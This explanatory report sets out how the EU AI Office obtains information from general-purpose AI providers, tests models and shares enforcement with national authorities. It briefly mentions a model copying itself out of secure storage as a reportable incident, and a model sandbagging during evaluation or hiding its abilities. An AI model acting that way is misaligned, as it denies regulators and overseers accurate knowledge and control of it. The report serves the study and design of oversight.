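# How a central AI regulator obtains information from model providers and shares enforcement with national authorities

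## Who supervises general-purpose AI in the European Union?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies that supply AI in the Union, wherever they have their headquarters, and divides supervision between the authorities of the 27 Member States and a central regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Much of what a regulator needs to know about such a model (how its developer tested it, which dangerous abilities the tests found, how well the safeguards hold) is in the developer's own files. The law therefore lets the AI Office demand that information and lets national authorities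 obtain some of it through the AI Office.

The Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets the old and new wording side by side in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Copies of the Act from before 27 July 2026 are out of date on several points of supervision.

### Models and systems

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants' CVs. A small software firm built the ranking tool and pays a large AI developer for access to the language model that reads the CVs. Under the Act, the ranking tool is an AI system and the language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. The large developer is the model's provider. The software firm is the system's provider, and also a "downstream provider" because it builds on a general-purpose model. The employer, who uses the tool at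 work, is a deployer.

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, add the rough guideline that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained at scale on a large amount of data.

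The duties for an AI system depend on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, lists CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk uses, while most other AI systems carry little or no risk and few duties. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, explains that the rules for models apply regardless of use, because one model forms the basis of many systems and the firms that build those systems need to understand the model.

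Supervision is divided along the same line, and there is a practical case for it. A national authority can examine the ranking tool where people use it, checking what employers feed into it and whether it marks down older applicants. The underlying model may sit in thousands of other tools across the Union. If 27 authorities each asked its developer for the same test results, they would duplicate work and might well reach different conclusions. The Commission therefore has exclusive competence over models. The drawback is that a national authority may trace a fault in the ranking tool to the model, which it has no power to supervise.

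The distinction between models and systems is less clear when one company makes both. A chatbot is a system, even when the company that runs it also trained the underlying model. A downstream firm that retrains a model on its own data may also become the provider of a new model. In its answers of March 2025, the European Commission took the view that such a firm's ordinary duties should cover only the modification, and said it was difficult to determine when a firm becomes a provider in this way.

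### The supervisory bodies

The **AI Office** is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency like the European Medicines Agency. Article 3 defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. A demand for documents from the AI Office is therefore legally a demand from the Commission, which also proposes Union legislation and promotes European industry. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by 2 August 2029 on whether the Union needs a separate agency for the task.

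The AI Office is small for the job. It has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave these figures in 2026 to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the Union had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. The total overstates the number of staff who supervise AI models, since the office has six units and, according to the European Commission, also promotes AI innovation and handles international relations.

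**Market surveillance authorities** supervise AI at the national level. The term comes from EU product law, where such authorities check that goods on sale are safe and lawful. Each Member State must appoint at least one for AI, and most will need several, because the Act assigns some systems to existing regulators. Financial supervisors, for instance, oversee the AI systems that banks use to provide financial services. Where a state has several authorities, one serves as the single point of contact for the EU and the public. The authorities take complaints, examine documentation and data, order corrections and impose penalties.

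Governments have been slow to set up the national authorities. The deadline for appointing them was 2 August 2025, yet in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 Member States, and three of those eight designations still awaited final adoption. It listed none for Germany or France.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the Union's own privacy regulator, acts as the market surveillance authority for AI that Union institutions, bodies and agencies use. This role does not cover the Court of Justice when it is acting as a court.

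Two further bodies advise the Commission. The **AI Board** consists of representatives of the Member States, one of whom chairs it. The AI Office runs its secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote. The Board coordinates national practice and advises the Commission on enforcing the rules for models, but it cannot overrule the Commission in a case. The **scientific panel** consists of experts who, under Article 68, must be independent of every AI provider and may not take instructions from anyone. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced the appointment of 60 experts, most of whom work in academia, for renewable terms of 24 months (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. National authorities can also call on the panel's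 experts, possibly for a fee.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in supervision. Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The new Article 75 gives the AI Office sole authority to supervise such systems, and extends the rule to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also covers AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions keep certain sectors with national authorities. Recital 31 of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), cites coherence, clarity, effectiveness and the reach of the systems concerned as reasons for the change. Under the new rule, if the large developer in the recruitment example started selling its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool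 as well as the model.

### What model providers must do

Article 53 contains the duties that apply to providers of general-purpose AI models at large. A provider must:

- write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties;
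- adopt a policy for complying with Union copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. A provider from outside the Union must first appoint a representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact instead of the provider. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public, is exempt from the documentation duties and doesn't need a representative, but it must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

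That exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risks are specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale to whatever others build on them. They have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers have to address dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

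A model can enter this class by two routes, and the usual one is through its capabilities. Article 51 covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In March 2025 the European Commission estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, so more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

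The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers book computing capacity long in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Act otherwise excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission interprets several duties, including this one, as applying during development. A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

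The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, even if the model falls below the computing threshold. It weighs criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

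Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against intrusion. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or which safeguards are adequate for a given risk.

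### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in some of that detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and are relevant to all model providers. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only models with systemic risk.

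Commitment 8 of the safety chapter shows how detailed the code is. A signatory must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), assign them within the company, and describe the assignment in a written safety framework. The commitment still needed interpreting, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of it alone, with a checklist for companies. Assigning these roles helps a regulator because the person named as a risk's owner is also the person to question about it.

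Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a provider signs. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. A signatory can use the code to show compliance, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed is adequate, but it is not legally presumed to comply. Only formal European standards carry that presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity by a binding act, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect.

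By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must prove in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the United States government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

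### The timetable

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus moved some of them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 53 and 55, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
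| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

The two high-risk dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities. Even after the new dates, the rules generally apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

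The central part of the system has therefore started well before much of the national part. National authorities can already act against prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and against breaches of the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. But the high-risk rules will not bind the firm that sells the CV-ranking tool until December 2027, while the developer of the model inside the tool has had duties since August 2025 if the model was released after that date.

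For the first of those years, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking the model rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the Union, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

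## What information can the AI Office demand from a model provider?

Article 91 of the Act is the legal basis for such a request. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask the provider of any general-purpose AI model for the documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

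The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach or opening a formal case. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, July 2026), allow it to use its investigative powers before it begins proceedings that could end in a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a choice between sending routine requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice, which would expose weak compliance early, and sending requests only after a specific failure, which would make the AI Office a reactive regulator. The wording of Article 91 permits both.

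### Existing documents and additional information

The provider should already have the documentation on file. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical file under Article 53 includes the model's architecture, its training, testing and validation data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The file must be current, so a request sent eight months after a model's release should produce a description of the model as it is at that point. Article 55, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to document its adversarial testing.

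In Article 91, the word "necessary" applies only to the additional information. A provider can hardly object that the AI Office does not need a document that the Act requires the provider to keep for inspection.

Article 91 does not list what counts as "additional information", and the phrase is broad enough to cover raw test logs, an internal memo on why the company released a model after a worrying result, or an answer that nobody at the company has yet written down. But the AI Office must need the information to assess compliance, so it should be able to name the duty that each question concerns. The Commission could not, for instance, use Article 91 to collect companies' technical plans to help it promote European industry.

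The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk may have few existing documents to hand over, because it is exempt from keeping the technical file. But Article 91 makes no exception for such providers, so the AI Office could still ask how the company respects copyright opt-outs, or whether it earns money from the model in a way that would disqualify it from the exemption.

### What a request must state, and who must answer

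A request must contain four elements:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information that the Commission requires;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The request's purpose matters most to the provider, which can object to questions that don't fit it. Article 91 sets no minimum period for the answer, whereas the European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings against it.

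The provider or its representative in the Union must supply the information. For a company, this duty falls on the people authorised by law or by the company's statutes to represent it, so their answer binds the company, whereas an email from its policy team might not. Lawyers may reply for their clients, but the client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

The scientific panel has to go through the Commission to request information from a provider. It submits a "duly substantiated" request to the Commission, which may then send the provider a request for information if the panel's access to the material is necessary and proportionate for its tasks. According to the European Commission, those tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models, so a request on the panel's behalf could cover more than whether one provider has followed the rules. This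 route also suits experts who suspect a danger but cannot yet substantiate it. For example, if published research suggested that a model gives useful help with dangerous biology, they might want the provider's own test results before deciding whether to issue a formal alert. Article 91 appears to contain a drafting error, because it cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, while Article 92 cites the same paragraph for the experts' qualifications.

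### The structured dialogue

Before it sends a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 does not prescribe a format, so the dialogue could consist of meetings, written questions or both. A provider has no right to insist on a dialogue first.

A dialogue with the provider before the request is useful because officials may not know what the company calls its tests, which team holds the results, or which version of a model customers actually use. A request based on wrong guesses would waste both sides' time.

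Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself. Paragraph 7, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, also allows the AI Office to hold a dialogue with the provider before requesting access to a model, to gather more information on "the internal testing of the model", the internal safeguards against systemic risks, and the provider's other procedures and measures for mitigating them. An outside tester would otherwise have to discover much of this by trial and error. If the provider explains that it tested its safeguards only with prompts in English, for example, the AI Office knows to try other languages. The AI Office may not need access at all if the provider produces thorough results for the danger in question.

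That last outcome matters because the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only where the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it must first find out what the provider already knows. Article 92 sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk, but the dialogue is just as useful there for deciding what to test.

A dialogue has no compulsory deadline and no formal warning about fines, so when an oral answer is important, the AI Office has good reason to repeat the question in a written request under Article 91.

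### What signatories of the Code must report

For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice should make many formal requests unnecessary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases its reporting duties mainly on two documents, the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report.

The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk across its models. For each of the Code's four specified risks, which range from chemical and biological attacks to harmful manipulation, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one above the model's current level. The company then describes the safeguards each tier requires, estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, and states who in the company is responsible for what. It must also disclose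 whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. These tiers and forecasts can give the AI Office some warning of new capabilities well before there is a finished model to examine.

The Model Report covers one model, or several if the risk assessment of one makes no sense without the others. Its main part is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. For example, if the company relies on a filter to stop users from obtaining attack code, one condition might be the discovery of a reliable way around the filter.

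The Code leaves some supporting detail with the company until the AI Office asks for it:

| Subject | What the AI Office receives unasked | What it receives on request |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Outline of architecture, training and versions; intended behaviour, including the system prompt | Detailed architecture; how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the company knows |
| Testing | All relevant evaluation results, with methods and scoring; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation; available reports by outside evaluators | Larger random samples; a detailed account of the evaluations and the strategies behind them |
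| Safeguards and mitigation | All safety mitigations, how they meet the Code's standard, and their limitations | A detailed description of the same mitigations |
| Security | The attackers the company aims to withstand; all security measures; available outside reviews | Records of security processes and key decisions |
| Incidents | Initial, intermediate and final reports on serious incidents | Records of how the company assessed and responded to the risk |
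| Decision to release | The justification, its safety margin and how the company reached the decision | Records of key decisions; reasons for relying on a particular practice |

The company must keep the detailed descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. It does not have to keep the records of key decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

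A signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of approving it internally. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it, which could matter for developers outside the Union whose governments classify some test results. The signatory sends updates to either document within five business days of approving them. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Smaller companies may give less detail.

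A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the office may not have the full report when the model is released. A company acting in good faith can submit the report up to 15 business days late if it immediately provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape.

Incident reports have shorter deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model copying itself out of secure storage. The first report covers the harm, the chain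 of events and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis.

Most of this information comes from the company being supervised, which chooses the tests, writes the account and draws the random samples. The Code includes some protection against companies presenting their models too favorably. The company must describe how much access, time and other resources its testers had, since a rushed test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the testers are outside evaluators, the company may instead arrange for them to give the AI Office this information directly. The Code also requires independent outside evaluations unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

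At least every 12 months, a signatory of the Code must assess whether it has kept to its own Framework and record any instances where it has not. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office its changes to the Framework, but not this assessment. The AI Office could formally request the assessment, and would probably want to if it were interested in how the company's daily practice differs from its written policy.

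### Companies outside the Code

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duty to answer under Article 91 as a signatory, but it should expect more questions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code.

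The European Commission (2025) says such companies may also face "a larger number of requests for information" and more requests for access to their models throughout the models' lifecycle. The stated reason is that the AI Office will understand less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. The policy applies chapter by chapter, so xAI can expect closer questioning about the two chapters it did not sign, and Meta, which signed none, about all three.

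The guidelines also call for every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it has signed the Code. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs companies to submit documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. These documents include Frameworks and Model Reports from signatories, and reports from non-signatories on how they intend to comply.

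Christoph expects visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories to give companies a tangible reason to sign the voluntary code. Critics could object that the Commission is using a legal power to push companies into signing. If a company has submitted nothing comparable to a Model Report, the Commission can fairly answer that it has to ask for what a signatory would have sent. That answer gets weaker as the company's own reporting improves. The guidelines are not binding, and Article 91 applies the same necessity test to everyone, so a non-signatory that has described its testing as fully as a signatory could reasonably object to extra questions.

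### What can prompt a request

The AI Office can act on its own initiative. Article 89 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) lets it take the necessary actions to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and with any code of practice they have joined. An unexplained gap in a Model Report, or an incident report that contradicts an earlier claim about a safeguard, could prompt a request for information.

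Article 89 also gives downstream providers a right to complain. The software firm with the CV-ranking tool could complain if the developer of the underlying language model refused to explain the model's known limitations. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complaint must allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55, explain why the complainant qualifies as a downstream provider, and contain enough information for the Commission to assess it. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision against the provider.

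Firms may hesitate to use this right against a supplier they depend on, because they cannot complain anonymously. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, reports that the Commission keeps personal data from a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused company can access the file when defending itself.

The channel is also limited to those who build AI systems on the model. The AI Office has a general complaints tool for the AI systems it supervises, but the European Commission excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 from it. A novelist who believes that a developer ignored her copyright opt-out can therefore use neither. She can still write to the AI Office, which may look into the matter on its own initiative.

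Employees are better placed than customers to know what a company has left out of its reports. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including staff, contractors, shareholders and board members. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure inbox that lets officials ask anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether it has the authority to handle the report, and to report on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

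A tip from inside a company can make a request much more precise. If an engineer reports that the company left a failed test out of its Model Report, the AI Office can ask for all tests of that type between two dates, without revealing that it knows about the missing one. An incomplete reply would then be a separate problem for the company.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it, which means at least 31 votes on a panel of 60. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use any of its powers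 over model providers, but it does not have to act on the alert.

National authorities can also prompt a request. The Act's recitals (SpringLex copy, 2024) provide for the AI Office to investigate a model provider at a market surveillance authority's request. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also provides for the AI Office to obtain documentation on an authority's behalf where this is strictly necessary for the authority's supervisory tasks.

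### An illustrative request about cyber misuse

In this invented example, a provider releases Model X, which has systemic risk. The provider states in its Model Report that a filter stops users from obtaining working attack code. Two months later, a security firm publishes a simple way around the filter.

Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, and Samwald and colleagues define it to include help with finding software vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks. The Code also requires companies to test how well their safeguards hold up when someone is trying to defeat them. The AI Office might therefore send a request with these elements:

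- **Legal basis:** Article 91(1), in connection with the duties in Article 55 to evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks.
- **Purpose:** to assess whether the provider adequately tested the filter in Model X before release, and whether it has dealt with the published bypass.
- **Deadline:** ten working days for existing documents and 20 for new written explanations.
- **Fines:** a notice of the fines under Article 101 for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

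To decide what to ask, officials could check each draft question against the purpose, look for the answer in the Model Report, and consider whether something less intrusive would do. Six draft questions might fare as follows:

| Draft question | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|
| What did tests of the released version's cyber abilities show, with the filter on and off? | Only in part. The Model Report should contain the main results, so the AI Office should ask for whatever is missing. |
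| How did testers try to defeat the filter before release, and how often did they succeed? | Yes. Success against ordinary users reveals little about determined attackers. |
| When did the company learn of the bypass, what has it changed, and what did any new tests show? | Yes. The Model Report predates these events. |
| Can the company supply 50 random transcripts from the cyber tests? | Yes, if officials doubt the scoring. The Code provides for larger samples on request. |
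| Can it supply every user conversation that the filter flagged in the past year? | No. Monthly totals and the company's own error estimates would serve the purpose without exposing private messages. |
| Can it supply the filter's full source code? | Not yet. The other answers may be enough, and Article 92 has its own conditions for access to source code. |

The AI Office can use arithmetic to justify the number of transcripts it demands. Suppose the company scored one transcript in ten wrongly, recording a successful attack as a failure. The chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains none of these errors is 0.9ⁿ. For the five samples in the Model Report, that is 59%, so officials would more often than not see nothing wrong. For 50 transcripts, it is about 0.5%, so the AI Office would need some further reason to demand 5,000.

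The wording of the purpose affects every row of the table. If the AI Office had given its purpose only as "to verify compliance with the AI Act", neither side could tell whether the flagged conversations were relevant, and the provider would have stronger grounds to contest the whole request.

The deadline should reflect the work involved. Test results and transcripts already exist, so ten working days seems reasonable. An account of the company's response to the bypass may take longer because it could require interviews with several teams. New tests would take longer still. Samwald and colleagues regard at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It is unclear whether Article 91 could compel the company to run new tests, because it refers to supplying information and does not mention producing new results. If the company had not retested its filter since the bypass became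 public, it could answer the third question truthfully by saying so, and the AI Office would then have to consider testing the model itself.

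## When can the AI Office test a model or order changes to it?

In the example of Model X, the AI Office asked about a failing safeguard and learned that the provider had not retested it. Article 92 of the Act allows the office to test the model itself, and Article 93 allows it to request changes to the model or even its removal from the market. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the practical arrangements for testing and contains a disputed power to block a model in an emergency. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

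The Commission published a draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments for four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). Two trade associations wanted narrower powers: CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet firms, and BSA (2026), a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported most of the draft and asked for more in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026).

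### The two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", which Article 92 does not define. The provider of Model X answered truthfully, but the AI Office still cannot tell whether the filter works, and more questions would not help because the results do not exist. The case is less clear when results exist but officials distrust them, since the provider could argue that officials should ask for more transcripts first.

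The other ground is an investigation of systemic risks at Union level. It covers only models with systemic risk and needs no prior request for information. The European Commission's text of Article 92 mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical trigger, but the office can start without one. The Commission would first have to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it wasn't already classified that way. Model X already is, so the published way around its filter could justify an investigation immediately.

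Before testing a model on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board. It does not need the Board's consent, and Article 92 sets no deadline or format for the consultation. Consulting the Board lets national governments pass on what their authorities have seen of the model in products. It also means more people know about a test before it starts. Oddly, Article 93 contains no such duty, so the AI Office can request a model's withdrawal without consulting the Board.

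### The access that the AI Office can demand

A request for access must contain much the same elements as a request for information, and must also give reasons. Under the Implementing Regulation, the request takes the form of a Commission decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The regulation names several forms of access, which suit different tests:

| Access to | What testers could do with it |
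|---|---|
| Programming interfaces (APIs) | Send the model thousands of prompts automatically and score the answers |
| Internal access | Use the company's own tools and unreleased versions |
| Source code | Check how filters and other safeguards around the model work |
| Model weights | Retrain the model to see what it can do without its safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version customers really use, and how well the company protects it |
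| System state | Inspect or change what the model is working with in the middle of a task |

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for more. In the draft, employee-level access was the last item on the list, and CCIA Europe complained that the wording seemed to imply an open-ended list. The final version confirmed that the list is open-ended, stating that access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have.

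BSA objected that the draft did not link access to the purpose of an evaluation, and the final text now requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This is looser than the "necessary and proportionate" standard that BSA proposed, but Article 78(2) of the Act, which CCIA Europe cites, already limits authorities to data strictly necessary for their powers. To test Model X's filter, officials need an API and a version with the filter switched off. They would struggle to justify demanding the weights unless, for instance, they suspected that the model was hiding some of its abilities.

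The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including for latency (the delay before the model answers) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). These can determine whether a test is feasible. Suppose officials want evidence that attacks get past the filter less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no success in 3,000 attempts would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If each attempt is a hacking task that takes the model half an hour, 3,000 attempts take about two months when run one after another, but only 30 hours if the provider lets testers run 50 at a time. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation. An automatic ban on accounts that send attack prompts would be one such constraint.

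#### Weights and hosting

BSA wanted the Commission to delete source code and model weights from the list. It had little chance on source code, because Article 92 explicitly mentions it. Its case on weights is stronger, because anyone who holds them can retrain and repurpose the model, and criminals and hostile states want to steal them. BSA also warned that governments with weaker security or rule of law might make the same demand. It suggested that officials work through a controlled API or in a secure environment where the developer keeps custody.

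Uuk had already argued that API access is not enough. He cites METR, an independent evaluator, which warned that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. The example shows that outside testers need more than a model's answers, but it supports access to the model's internal reasoning more directly than access to its weights. The final text keeps the weights on the list but does not require a copy to leave the company's premises, so the Commission could make BSA's secure environment a condition of access.

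Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test models both before and after the company adds safeguards, because testing only the finished product can miss dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide. The final regulation contains no such clause, but employee-level access should allow the same tests wherever the company's staff can use a version without safeguards.

Providers may also be unable to give access to the infrastructure that hosts their models. Many offer their models through other companies' cloud platforms and, as BSA pointed out, may have no legal right to let officials in. An open-weight model may run on thousands of computers that its developer has no connection to. BSA asked the Commission to require access only to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the Commission did not add this limit. However, the Commission can fine a provider for failing to give access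 only if the failure was intentional or negligent, which should protect a company that could not comply.

#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this power because a company that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe answered that logs are part of the cybersecurity required under Article 55, and BSA said that a provider without logs cannot check whether testers used their access only for the stated purpose.

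The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text drops the power to order removal. How much the remaining power to disable logging matters depends on how testers access the model. Logs of prompts sent through an API would reveal the tests, and API access does not ordinarily let anyone copy the weights. If testers work with the weights directly, a gap in the logs could conceal a theft. The AI Office could hide the content of its tests and still leave a record of who connected and how much data they transferred out. The words "to the extent necessary" arguably require it to do so.

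The regulation includes little about the length or results of evaluations. Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and for published summaries of the findings. The Commission adopted neither proposal, so these rules don't require it to tell the public what a test found.

### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It will probably need them, because the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

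The Commission can choose these experts in three ways. It usually issues a public call for expressions of interest, from which it may build a standing list and later appoint experts without a new procedure. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through a procedure under the Union's financial rules. CCIA Europe objected to the use of panel members, arguing in part that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. However, Article 92 expressly allows experts "from the scientific panel". The association's other concern, impartiality, is harder to dismiss. The regulation does not exclude a panel member who voted to issue an alert about a model, and that member might not be the best person to test whether the alert was justified.

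Evaluators must be as independent of AI providers as members of the scientific panel must be. To assess this, the Commission must look at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, at earlier evaluations they have done for the Commission, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an evaluator, so a researcher who finished a consulting job for a rival developer eight months ago could still qualify.

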